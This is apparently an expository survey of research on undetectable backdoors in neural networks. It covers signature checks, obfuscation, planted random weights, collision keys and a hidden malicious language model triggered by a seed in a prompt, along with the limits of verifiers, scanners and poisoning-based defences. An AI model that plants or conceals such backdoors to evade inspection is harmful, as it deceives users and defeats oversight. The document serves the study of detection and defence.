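Each contradiction a solver finds can rule out many possibilities at once, so it doesn't have to try them one at a time. Experiments on hash functions give some idea of how much this helps. In *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024) used a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. They looked for collisions, pairs of different inputs with the same hash. The standard hash function SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test attacks on versions with fewer steps. The solver alone found collisions for at most 28 steps. With a computer algebra system that detected contradictions the solver had missed, they reached 38 steps, but only after changing the starting values that the standard prescribes. A specialised search tool had already found a collision of this kind.

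These results measure the difficulty of forgery only indirectly. If two messages have the same hash, a signature on one is also valid for the other, but a tester would still need the planter to sign one of them. Opening the backdoor without any signature is generally harder. The SAT solver also received the hash function as a logical formula, whereas a network verifier would have to work through weights and ReLUs. Both differences suggest that a verifier would do worse against a full-strength signature check than the SAT solver did against SHA-256. It would probably run out of time and return "unknown".

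An exact verifier can still show that an honest network lacks the signature backdoor. In the experiments by Suresh and colleagues, for example, α,β-CROWN's proofs for CIFAR-10 photographs covered every change of up to 1/255 per pixel value, so they rule out a signature hidden in the lowest digits of those values. If the network had this backdoor, a sound verifier could not give such a proof for any photograph. A customer who accepts only networks with such proofs is protected against the signature backdoor, as long as the network is small enough to verify.

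A "violated" verdict would not show how dangerous the network is. Goldwasser and colleagues mention earlier work in which Garg and colleagues used signatures to protect a classifier. Inputs that fool this classifier may exist, but no efficient attacker can find them. An exact verifier with unlimited time would treat it the same as a backdoored network. The backdoored network is dangerous because somebody holds the signing key, but its mathematical description doesn't show whether anyone does.

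### The check is visible in the weights

Someone with white-box access may notice a second computation that runs alongside the classifier and can override it. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge this and do not try to disguise the check. Access to the weights still doesn't help anyone activate the backdoor, because the proof holds even against a forger who has the verification key and everything else in the model.

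Goldwasser and colleagues show that the signature check fits into four layers for certain signature schemes based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, so a classifier with at least four layers would need no extra ones. They expect such a network to look more natural than one with an arbitrary signature check attached, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss the check.

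An inspector can thus learn that a backdoor exists without being able to produce a trigger. With accidental triggers, by contrast, a solver could produce a trigger but couldn't show that anyone had planted it. A loan classifier has no obvious need to verify signatures, so a bank that recognised a signature check in one would have good reason to reject the model. An exact verifier would be little help in recognising the check, because it analyses which outputs the network can produce, not how the network computes them.

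A bank that overlooked the signature check could not rely on further training to remove it. Gradient descent adjusts the weights according to the network's outputs on training examples, and none of the bank's examples would contain a valid signature. Goldwasser and colleagues say that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive this kind of training. They also prove more generally that any network can be rewritten as one of similar size, with one extra layer, that computes the same function and that gradient descent doesn't change at all.

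### Hiding the check with obfuscation

A planter can hide the check from someone who has the weights by obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same outputs but is hard to understand. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) assumes that honest suppliers also obfuscate their networks. They might do so to protect trade secrets or private training data while letting customers run the model on their own machines.

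They use a precise form called indistinguishability obfuscation, which applies to Boolean circuits, or programs built from "and", "or" and "not" gates. If two circuits are the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient tester can tell which of the two it has received after obfuscation. For example, one circuit could compute (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b², with idle gates added to the smaller one to match their sizes. This guarantee does not cover circuits whose outputs differ, even on a single input.

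An honest supplier trains a network, translates it into a Boolean circuit, obfuscates the circuit and translates the result back into a ReLU network. A dishonest supplier follows the same steps but adds a backdoor before the obfuscation. The honest and backdoored circuits give different outputs on triggered inputs, so the definition of obfuscation doesn't by itself guarantee that they are indistinguishable. The proof also needs the backdoor to check for its trigger in a way that nobody can distinguish from a check that no input passes.

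Kalavasis and colleagues explain why building this lock from 3-SAT fails. In that construction, the backdoored model would contain a satisfiable formula, the honest model would contain an unsatisfiable one, and the satisfying assignment would be the trigger. NP-completeness suggests that no efficient algorithm solves every formula, but the tester in the game only has to handle the formula it is given. For any particular satisfiable formula, there is a simple tester with a satisfying assignment built in. The planter needs problems that are hard on average when drawn at random, and nobody has shown that SAT provides such problems.

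A pseudorandom generator does supply them, if one-way functions exist. It takes a short random string, the seed, and produces a string twice as long that no efficient program can distinguish from a truly random one. With a 128-bit seed, it has at most 2¹²⁸ possible outputs among the 2²⁵⁶ strings of 256 bits. A truly random 256-bit string therefore has at most one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being an output.

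The lock contains a 256-bit target and opens when the input contains a seed that generates it. In the version for classifiers, the input must also carry a valid signature, which makes the backdoor non-replicable. The proof then compares three models:

- The honest model has no lock.
- The decoy has a lock with a truly random target. Almost certainly no seed generates this target, so the lock never opens and the decoy computes the same function as the honest model. After obfuscation, no efficient tester can tell them apart.
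- The backdoored model has a lock whose target comes from a secret seed. A tester that could distinguish it from the decoy could also distinguish the generator's output from a random string.

No efficient tester can distinguish the honest model from the decoy, or the decoy from the backdoored model, so none can distinguish the honest model from the backdoored one.

Suppose that changing only the lowest digits of an input never alters the honest model's answer. The decoy almost certainly has the same property, but the backdoored model does not. An exact verifier must therefore give different answers for the two, and if it did so in polynomial time, it would distinguish two models that no efficient tester can tell apart. An inspector who could see the signature check could infer that a trigger existed, but obfuscation makes even that infeasible.

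The formal theorem assumes that one-way functions and an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator for polynomial-size circuits exist. It covers any trained network whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. Each such network can be given a backdoor that is non-replicable and white-box undetectable among honestly obfuscated networks. For any tolerance ε chosen in advance, the planter can bring the output within ε of a desired value by changing each input value by at most ε.

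### How realistic the obfuscated models are

Kalavasis and colleagues call their constructions "purely theoretical". Some candidate methods for indistinguishability obfuscation rest on well-studied assumptions, but Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, describe the resulting constructions as inefficient and far from practical. They also object that the honest models are contrived because they too must contain obfuscated circuits.

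This objection would remain even if obfuscation took little computation. The theorem shows that a backdoored network can be indistinguishable from other obfuscated networks, but inspectors could still tell that it was obfuscated. Kalavasis and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing out that Microsoft distributes Office as binary code without the source code. A supplier of neural networks might do something similar. But obfuscation is meant to make the weights reveal little more than queries would, so a customer who accepts an obfuscated network gives up most of the benefit of white-box access, including, as the theorem shows, the chance to detect a backdoor.

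The result for language models also assumes a way to hide a string of bits in a prompt without changing its apparent meaning, because text has no low-order digits in which to hide a seed. Kalavasis and colleagues suggest typos as an example, with the usual spelling of a word standing for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 suitable words, about half of them misspelled. Kalavasis and colleagues don't construct a more practical method.

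If such a method, one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation all exist, a supplier can hide a second, malicious language model inside an honest one. The malicious model takes over whenever the prompt contains the seed. No efficient tester, even with all the weights, can distinguish the result from an honestly obfuscated language model. Kalavasis and colleagues don't claim non-replicability here, and anyone who learned the seed could use it in other prompts.

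*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) cites a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues that writes the trigger check directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

### What an efficient certifier must reject

Undetectable backdoors limit every efficient certifier, whether or not it uses a solver. A certifier is any procedure that accepts a model only if the model satisfies a stated property, such as giving the same answer after every small change to the input. The limit applies when the backdoored models in some family all violate the property and no efficient tester can tell them from honestly trained models.

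An efficient certifier can serve as a tester in the game if a rejection counts as a guess of "backdoored". Let a be the probability that it accepts an honest model and b the probability that it accepts a backdoored one. Its advantage is |a − b|, which must be negligible. A sound certifier never accepts a model that violates the property, so b is 0 and a is negligible. It must therefore reject almost every honest model in the family, even if all of them satisfy the property.

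Allowing the certifier a few mistakes doesn't help much, because it can't accept honest models much more often than backdoored ones. If it wrongly accepts 1% of backdoored models, it can accept only about 1% of honest ones.

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine an ideal training algorithm that produces robust classifiers, whose answers never change under a small change to the input. If there is an undetectable backdoor for that algorithm, a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that no efficient tester can distinguish from a robust one but that can be fooled on every input. The reasoning doesn't depend on how the training algorithm works, so it would also apply to methods not yet invented.

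The plain signature backdoor is undetectable only to testers without access to the weights, so the argument rules out only certifiers that just query the network. A certifier with the weights can look for the signature check or try to prove robustness, as α,β-CROWN did for the CIFAR-10 photographs. For obfuscated networks, the argument also rules out certifiers that have all the weights.

DeepPoly, the method Pham and Sun used, computes sound bounds in polynomial time. If the cryptographic assumptions hold, it would return "unknown" for nearly every network in the obfuscated family, honest or backdoored. An exact verifier with a polynomial time limit would do the same. Without the limit, it would eventually accept the honest networks that satisfy the property and reject the backdoored ones. The argument doesn't rule this out, because it applies only to methods that run in polynomial time.

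The argument also assumes that the certifier receives only the model. A supplier could hand over the original circuit and the random choices made during obfuscation, so that the customer could repeat the obfuscation and compare the results, but this would give up the secrecy that obfuscation was meant to provide. The customer could also refuse obfuscated networks. That would defeat this construction, but not other constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues that hide the backdoor in a network's random weights and need no obfuscation.

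## Backdoors hidden in the random weights of a network

A trainer draws a network's initial weights at random, and some designs keep part of them unchanged throughout training. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a planter who controls only these random numbers can still hide a backdoor. The planter runs the honest training algorithm on the honest data but draws the random weights from a slightly different distribution. The resulting network has the same layout as an honest one and its weights look just as random, so an inspector has no signature check to recognise and no obfuscated circuit to refuse.

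They give two such constructions, both for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. No efficient tester wins the undetectability game from the previous section against either, even when given all the weights, the training data and the random numbers. The two proofs rely on different assumptions.

### Fourier features and continuous learning with errors

A random Fourier feature is cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b)), where ⟨g, x⟩ is a weighted sum of the inputs x, the weights g come from a normal distribution, and b is a random constant. The network computes many such features, and training adjusts only the weights that combine them into a score. The sign of the score determines which of two labels the network assigns.

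The cosine changes sign when ⟨g, x⟩ + b grows by a whole number plus ½. Suppose the sum is 0.1, which makes the feature cos 36°, or about 0.81. Adding a vector s with ⟨g, s⟩ = 2.5 to the input raises the sum to 2.6 and changes the feature to about −0.81. If ⟨g, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus ½ for every hidden unit, adding s to any input reverses the sign of every feature and therefore of the score. The planter therefore picks s first and then draws random weights that meet this condition.

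Continuous learning with errors is the problem of detecting a pattern hidden along a secret direction in random data. In its standard form, a solver receives many pairs, each a random point y with normally distributed coordinates and a number between 0 and 1. Either the numbers are random too, or each is the fractional part of γ⟨y, w⟩ plus a little noise, where w is the secret direction and γ is a known scale. The solver has to decide which. In the variant that matters for the backdoor, the pattern is in the points themselves. They lie in thin, evenly spaced layers along the secret direction and look normally distributed in every other direction. Anyone who knows the direction can see the layers at once, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the direction when there are hundreds of dimensions.

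The problem is hard if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, because an efficient test for the layers could be used to solve even the hardest instances of those lattice problems. Locks built from 3-SAT have no such guarantee.

### ReLU networks and sparse PCA

For a hidden layer of ReLUs, Goldwasser and colleagues use a different problem, based on principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which a cloud of points spreads out most. The weight vectors of the hidden units form a cloud that is equally wide in every direction in the honest network, but wider along a secret direction v in the backdoored one. This direction involves only a few coordinates. If the planter moves an input along v, the hidden units respond more strongly than those of an honest network would, which can change the label.

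Sparse PCA detection is the problem of deciding which of two distributions a set of points came from. The first is a normal distribution with variance 1 in all d coordinates. The second is the same except that its variance along a direction v is raised to 1 + θ, where v has only k nonzero coordinates. If θ is large, ordinary PCA reveals v. For smaller θ, a tester could still try every choice of k coordinates, but for d = 512 and k = 22 there are about 2 × 10³⁸ choices, almost as many as there are 128-bit keys. No known efficient method detects the raised variance at every value of θ for which this exhaustive search would.

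The evidence for this comes from the planted clique problem. A solver receives a random graph of n nodes, where each pair is linked with probability ½, and must decide whether someone has added links to connect every pair within some group of k nodes. Computer scientists believe that no efficient algorithm can do this when k is well below √n. This assumption is less secure than the lattice assumption because it is about typical random graphs and nobody has derived it from the hardness of a worst-case problem.

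Few people deploy networks of either kind. Goldwasser and colleagues' signature-based backdoor survives further training, but they leave open whether these two backdoors would.

### From random networks to trained ones

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, extend the sparse PCA argument to trained image classifiers. (Their summary of the 2022 paper says the Fourier-feature result also rests on sparse PCA, but it rests on continuous learning with errors.) Trained weights don't follow any known distribution, so the undetectability game has no obvious honest model. Choudhary and colleagues construct one by adding normally distributed noise to some of the weights in the last layers of a trained classifier. The backdoored model has the same kind of noise plus an extra component along a secret sparse direction. They claim that, if sparse PCA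 detection is hard, every efficient tester's advantage in telling the two models apart shrinks towards zero as the layers get wider.

A detector that could tell the two models apart could also be used to solve the sparse PCA problem. Someone could scale the problem's points to the size of the noise, add them to the original weights and run the detector on the resulting network. That network is a backdoored model if the cloud of points is wider along a secret direction, and a clean reference if the cloud is equally wide in every direction.

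This match is exact only if the strength of the extra component varies at random between the classes. In the experiments, however, the target label always gets the strongest component, and the others are also assigned in a deliberate order. The guarantee is also weaker than the one for signatures, because the theorem gives no rate at which the advantage shrinks. Algorithms that solve sparse PCA faster than exhaustive search rule out a negligible advantage in the cryptographic sense.

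Choudhary and colleagues tested three network designs on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, house numbers and German traffic signs. The trigger is one fixed pattern that changes each pixel by at most 24/255. The table gives averages over ten runs. The last column shows how often the same trigger produced the target label before the network's weights were altered.

| Images | Network | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success rate | Same trigger, original network |
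|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Small convolutional | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | 0.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | 18.6% |
| House numbers | Small convolutional | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 28.6% |
| House numbers | ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 0.9% |
| House numbers | Vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 0.4% |
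| Traffic signs | Small convolutional | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 11.6% |
| Traffic signs | ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 2.8% |
| Traffic signs | Vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 1.2% |

The success rates on traffic signs varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 24 to 29 percentage points. The effects of further training on a few hundred clean images also varied. On CIFAR-10, the backdoor in the vision transformer still worked on more than 99% of images after 20 passes through the data. On house numbers, the success rate for ResNet-18 fell from 80.4% to 3.1%.

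Three scanners that try to reconstruct triggers (Neural Cleanse, FeatureRE and UNICORN) then scanned ten backdoored models and ten clean references for each of the nine combinations. Their advantage averaged 0.12. FeatureRE usually flagged either every model or none, and UNICORN reached 0.50 on two of the nine combinations. A scanner that flags 30% of models at random would show an advantage of about 0.16 in a test of this size, because the measure counts any difference between the two groups as positive. The results are therefore consistent with the scanners being unable to detect the backdoor at all, but ten models of each kind are too few to rule out a modest real advantage.

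### The tested models against the theorem

The theorem covers every efficient test, including measuring accuracy. On house numbers, the clean ResNet-18 references averaged 94.3% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, while the backdoored ones averaged 85.2% with a standard deviation of 5.2 points. Flagging every model below 93% would probably work much better than any of the three scanners. The vision transformers lost so little accuracy that this test would be little use on them.

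The size of the extra component, θ, supports the same conclusion. The theorem requires θ to be small compared with k√(log d / t), where t is the number of altered weight vectors. For ResNet-18, with d = 512, k = 22 and t = 10, that expression is about 17. Choudhary and colleagues report values of θ/k between 419 and 1,164, so θ was at least 9,200, more than 500 times that value.

A condition on how quantities grow doesn't set an exact limit at d = 512, and Choudhary and colleagues argue that θ/k doesn't rise with the width of the layer. But a direct calculation also shows that the component is easy to detect for someone who has the original weights, which the reduction treats as known. They can subtract those weights and measure what remains. In units of the noise, the squared length of the change to one class's weights averages 512 in the reference and more than 9,700 in the backdoored model.

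A customer usually has no copy of the original weights, so the backdoor may still be hard to find in practice. The evidence for this is that three existing scanners failed to detect it. The sparse PCA theorem would support the conclusion only if the component were much fainter, and the experiments don't show whether a component that faint would still make the network give inputs with the trigger the target label.

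### Is the reference model clean?

The argument also depends on the reference model being clean. Choudhary and colleagues call a classifier clean if it performs its task and has no trigger that an attacker planted. They assume that the original network is clean because it came from honest training, then argue that a little noise doesn't change its labels and so can't create a trigger.

The paper's proof covers inputs on which the original network's top label wins by a clear margin, and it assumes that almost all natural images meet this condition. The assumption doesn't cover images with a trigger added, which are not natural images and are the inputs that matter most. The paper also states several times that the noisy network gives the same label as the original on every input, but the two agreed on between 97.2% and 99.97% of the test images.

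The larger difficulty is that honest training doesn't prevent triggers, as the accidental ones in Pham and Sun's clean networks showed. The last column of the table shows the same effect in the original CIFAR-10 vision transformers, where nobody had planted anything. The trigger succeeded on 18.6% of images on average, with a standard deviation of 35.5 percentage points over ten runs, so it must have worked on more than three quarters of the images in at least one run.

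Suppose an exact verifier checks whether any fixed change of at most 24/255 per pixel gives the target label on three quarters of the test images. Such a change exists for the original network, so a verifier would be right to reject both it and its backdoored version. The earlier argument that efficient certifiers must reject almost all honest models applies only where those models satisfy the property. Nobody has proved this for the trained networks in these experiments. Verifiers are also far from being able to check the property, since 24/255 is four times the largest change in Banerjee and Singh's CIFAR-10 tests.

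### A backdoor that gives its owner no advantage

An undetectable backdoor isn't necessarily useful to the planter. Most classifiers give wrong answers after small, well-chosen changes to the input, and anyone with the weights can look for such changes. A backdoor can meet the 2022 definitions even if it lets the planter do nothing that an outsider can't.

Bogdanov and colleagues report that the Fourier-feature backdoor would fail such a requirement, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. They credit the observation to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds, but the key is of little use to an attacker. The main danger to a user of the network would be its ordinary vulnerability to adversarial examples, which exists whether or not anyone planted a backdoor.

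Bogdanov and colleagues measure how much the key helps the backdoor's owner. Their backdoor produces collisions, which are pairs of different inputs to which the network gives almost the same output. They define the backdoor's strength as δ₁/δ₀, where δ₀ is the largest gap between the two outputs for any pair the owner makes with the key, and δ₁ is a gap so small that any efficient outsider has only a negligible chance of finding even one pair within it. If the strength is 1 or less, the key may be worthless.

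### Inputs that collide

The construction applies to networks that meet three constraints. The first layer must multiply the n input values by a random matrix A with m rows, where m is smaller than n, and training must leave this matrix unchanged. Such matrices are commonly used to shorten long lists of data because they roughly preserve the distances between typical points. The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning that they neither stretch nor shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors. Ordinary ReLUs violate this because they send all negative values to zero, so Bogdanov and colleagues use "leaky" ReLUs, which multiply negative values by a small number such as 0.01. Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel values are.

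The key is a list z of n entries, each +1 or −1, for which Az is almost zero. To use it, the owner adds z to any input x. Because A(x + z) = Ax + Az, the first layer gives almost the same result for x and x + z, and the later layers can't make the difference large.

The one-row matrix (0.8, −1.3, 0.5) shows how this works. Its entries add up to zero, so z = (1, 1, 1) is a perfect key. The input (10, 20, 30) gives 8 − 26 + 15 = −3, and (11, 21, 31) gives 8.8 − 27.3 + 15.5 = −3. With three inputs, anyone can find the key by trying eight sign patterns, but with the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image there are about 10²³⁶ patterns. An efficient way to find pairs of inputs as close as the owner's would disprove assumptions about lattices that also underlie new encryption standards.

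Unlike all the earlier backdoors, this one keeps the network's output nearly the same when the owner makes a change that would normally move it a long way. The output for x + z is always close to the output for x, so the owner can't steer an input to a target label, and there is no attack success rate to measure. Adding z changes each pixel by only 1 or −1, which is barely visible, but the owner can add 20z instead. The output gap stays tiny because the larger change increases it by at most a factor of 20 in the first layer. In a system that compares images by their outputs, a heavily altered picture would still match the original. Bogdanov and colleagues mention false matches and missed matches in sensitive systems as possible harms.

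### Why the planted matrix looks random

The planter first chooses a key z, which is a pattern of signs, and then draws a random matrix A subject to the condition that Az is small. This leaves very little trace in A, because random matrices drawn without a planted key also have keys. Such a matrix with m rows and n columns usually has some sign pattern z that makes every entry of Az as small as about √n/2^(n/m), although nobody knows how to find it efficiently.

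Planting makes a matrix more likely in proportion to the number of keys it has, since each key is another way to arrive at that matrix. If all matrices had the same number of keys, the planted distribution would be identical to the honest one. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the number varies little when m is much smaller than n, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is small. This distance is the largest advantage any tester can have, however much computing power it uses, so the backdoor is statistically undetectable. The 2022 constructions and that of Choudhary and colleagues are only computationally undetectable, so their proofs do not limit a tester with unlimited time.

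By the theorem, the distance is at most roughly √(m/n), and the strength is at least roughly 2^(n/m)/√(nm) divided by a factor for the distortion in the later layers. Both bounds improve as the first layer compresses the input more. The table evaluates them without constants, logarithmic factors or later layers.

| Rows m | Inputs n | Distance, √(m/n) | Strength, 2^(n/m)/√(nm) | Advantage of a simple test |
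|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 784 | 0.57 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| 78 | 784 | 0.32 | 4 | 0.09 |
| 30 | 784 | 0.20 | 500,000 | 0.06 |
| 1,500 | 150,000 | 0.10 | 8 × 10²⁵ | 0.03 |

The first row matches the size of the demonstration network that Bogdanov and colleagues built. The theorem guarantees nothing useful there, because the strength is below 1 and the bound on the distance would allow a tester an advantage of more than a half. The last row corresponds to a full-size colour photograph and strong compression, and its guaranteed strength is 8 × 10²⁵. With leaky ReLUs of slope 0.01, each later layer can reduce the strength by a factor of 100, so ten layers could reduce it to about 800,000.

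The simple test in the last column sums the squares of the matrix's entries. For 256 rows and 784 columns, an honest matrix gives 200,704 on average. A planted one gives about 256 less, because it has almost no component along z. Random variation of about 630 either way hides most of this difference. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that no test can improve on this one by more than a logarithmic factor. A detector's advantage is therefore small but real, whereas against a signature backdoor it would be negligible.

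That advantage grows if a supplier plants keys in many models. Over 100 models with independent matrices of this size, the combined shortfall would be about four times the random variation, and the test would tell a dishonest supplier from an honest one about 96% more often than chance. With the sizes in the last row, the advantage over 100 models would be only about 0.28.

### Stronger keys than honest matrices have

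The demonstration network takes a small picture of clothing and returns an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the image. It does not classify the image itself because a classifier with ten outputs would need a second compressing layer, which the constraints forbid. A simple classifier using these embeddings labelled about 89% of test images correctly, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. Bogdanov and colleagues call the network a proof of concept and did not estimate the statistical distance for its actual settings.

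Separate tests on single matrices used much stronger planted keys than the theorem allows. For a matrix A with 20 rows and 100 columns, the planted key z gave an Az of length 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Without the key, the shortest Az found by three search programs had length 0.09, more than 300 million times as long. In trials with up to 50 columns, a fourth program, which looks for short vectors in lattices, recovered such keys only when Az was extremely short.

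Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that these keys are no longer statistically undetectable. The chance that an honest matrix of this size has a sign pattern that good is far below one in 10¹⁰⁰. A tester with unlimited time could search all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, and finding one that good would show that somebody had tampered with the matrix. With keys this strong, the existence of a collision would therefore be evidence of planting. Bogdanov and colleagues think it plausible that no efficient test can detect the tampering, but they have not proved it.

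### What an exact verifier would report

For keys within the theorem's limits, it is not. The absence of collisions is a formal property: no two different inputs give outputs within δ of each other. Like the property that Fukuda and colleagues verify with SABRE, it compares two runs of the same network, but it requires the outputs to be far enough apart rather than close enough together. A solver can represent it with two copies of the network and whole-number inputs.

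If δ is large enough to include the owner's pairs, an exact verifier will find a violation in the backdoored network. It will almost always find one in an honest network too, because an honest matrix also has sign patterns that make Az that small. Changing δ or choosing another property doesn't help. If the total variation distance is 0.1, the shares of honest and backdoored models with any given property of the weights differ by at most 0.1, even if no computer could check that property in practice.

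Even with unlimited time, a verifier can't reliably tell backdoored networks from honest ones here, though it could in the obfuscated family. The difference is that somebody has the key to a backdoored network, and, as with the signature backdoor, you can't tell this from the weights.

Evidence about the key has to come from outside the network. If someone produces a working key z, anyone can check it by running the network on an all-zero input and on z and comparing the outputs. An outsider could not have found z efficiently, so having it is good evidence of having planted it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that an honest trainer could use this to prove ownership of a model. A customer who wants assurance before any key appears would need to know how the random numbers were chosen, for example by supplying them to the trainer.

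Running a fast exact verifier on an untampered network of this kind would also give the user a usable backdoor. The verifier's counterexample would be a pair of colliding inputs, and the difference between them would work much like a planted key. Adding that difference to any other input would again leave the output almost unchanged.

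## Theorems and methods that leave room for defence

In every undetectable backdoor described so far, the planter writes a signature check into the model or chooses its random weights, and does not rely on poisoned data. In an October 2026 preprint, Kaneko argues that a planter who can only poison the training data cannot get the same protection from detection.

### Poisoning as a form of teaching

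Every backdoor has a trigger rule V, which returns 1 for inputs that should activate the backdoor and 0 for all others. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, the planter draws inputs from a distribution of their choice, labels them according to V and passes them to a training procedure. The procedure's design, settings and random numbers must not depend on V. Installation succeeds if, on inputs from the same distribution, the trained model nearly always gives the malicious output when V(x) = 1 and hardly ever when V(x) = 0.

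Kaneko's lemma is that any such training procedure is a learning algorithm for V. The proof is to run the procedure on the labelled sample, then classify a new input as a trigger if the trained model gives the malicious output. V affects the model only through the labels, so this classifier has learned V from examples, and its error rate is at most the larger of the backdoor's two error rates. A defender with as many labelled examples as the planter used can therefore rerun the procedure and get an equally accurate copy of V.

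The lemma also implies that if no efficient program can learn V from examples, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. A secret key doesn't help the planter, because a defender with full access can read a key that arrives with the input, and a key in the weights could only have got there through the labels.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and took the remainder after division by 1,024. A remainder of 512 or more made the input a trigger. In the easy version, one weight was 1 and the rest were 0, so an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The planter fine-tuned a model to respond to the triggers, and the defender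 fine-tuned another copy of the same model to recognise them. The training data contained 10,000 triggers. The table shows their accuracy on new inputs, where guessing gives 50%.

| Model | Easy rule, planter | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, planter | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
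| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the planter's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorised examples without learning the rule. A poisoner would need ordinary fine-tuning to install such a rule, and the experiment shows that it can't. The experiment doesn't show that every efficient procedure would fail, because sixteen numbers are too few for cryptographic hardness.

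In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained every string on a secret list of up to ten. Kaneko tried sample sizes of 30, 100, 300 and so on up to 10,000. To get below a 5% error, the defender needed either the same sample size as the planter or the next size up. Kaneko also tested three published attacks that use sentence structure, writing style or word statistics as the trigger. The planter's accuracy was 86%, 79% and 90% respectively, and the defender's was 84%, 80% and 88%.

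All of this assumes that the defender already has labelled triggers, for example from an investigation after an attack. Kaneko also tested the case where the defender has none and uses Piccolo, a program that reconstructs likely triggers from a model. This worked about as well as true labels for one or two strings, but with ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples.

Reconstructing the rule also helps the defender only a little. It lets the defender check whether a given input is a trigger, but a defender who has the model and recognises the malicious output can do that by running the model, even with a signature backdoor. The theorem does not help anyone decide whether an unfamiliar model has a backdoor. Its limit on the planter is more useful, because it means that someone who supplies only labels can't install a rule that is too hard to learn. The limit does not cover a poisoner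 who designs the training inputs around a secret key.

### Judging one input at a time

In the undetectability game, the tester has to judge a model without seeing a triggered input. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender is given one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. Such a defence runs while the model is in use and does not have to show that the model is free of triggers.

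In their game, the attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an honest function f from a known family of functions with outputs 0 and 1. The trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. Next, the attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same family, which must differ from f at x* but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and must say which pair it received.

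It is essential that the attacker chooses f before learning x*. With the family of functions that return 1 on exactly one input, an attacker who already knew x* could choose an f that returns 1 only at x* and an f* that returns 1 only at some other random point. The backdoor would be that f* does not return 1 at x*. In both cases the defender would see a function that returns 1 at a random point, together with an unrelated random input, and could only guess whether the function was f or f*.

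If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends on the family's VC dimension, d, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. Functions on a line that return 1 above some threshold have a VC dimension of 1, because they can give a single point either label but cannot label the left of two points 1 and the right one 0. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best defender's error rate is proportional to d × ε, up to the 50% that guessing gives.

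The defender draws random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and uses these labelled examples to predict the label of the suspicious input. It repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the function's label for the suspicious input, the defender reports a trigger. Suppose d is 100 and ε is 1 in 100,000. With 20,000 inputs per prediction, the chance that a sample includes any point where f and f* differ is at most 20%, so most votes come from clean samples. The proof gives an overall error of about 1.5%.

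These numbers are much worse for neural networks, whose VC dimension grows with the number of parameters. If d is a million and ε is one in a billion, the same calculation requires 200 million inputs per prediction. The prediction method in the proof also takes exponential time.

An efficient defence exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the family, that is, closely approximate any function in it from random labelled examples. The defender uses the algorithm's predictions. But defence can also be easier than learning, and decision trees are a natural example. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. The defender only has to check how deep that leaf is.

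Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bits, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, and f* differs from f on at most 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs. A leaf at depth 30 receives 2⁻³⁰ of all inputs, so fewer than one input in a million reaches a leaf at depth 30 or deeper. The random trigger therefore almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth a ≤ 29 in the original tree. Let b be the depth of the leaf it reaches in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, and these make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵃ⁺ᵇ⁾ of all inputs. So a + b must be at least 60, and b at least 31. A defender who rejects every input that reaches depth 30 catches the trigger and almost never rejects an ordinary input.

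Obfuscation rules out an efficient defence for general polynomial-size Boolean circuits, under the same assumptions as the obfuscated backdoors described earlier. The attacker starts with an obfuscated function whose outputs look like random bits and reverses the output at x*. The defender can't predict the original output, and the obfuscation hides the change. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth allow an efficient defence.

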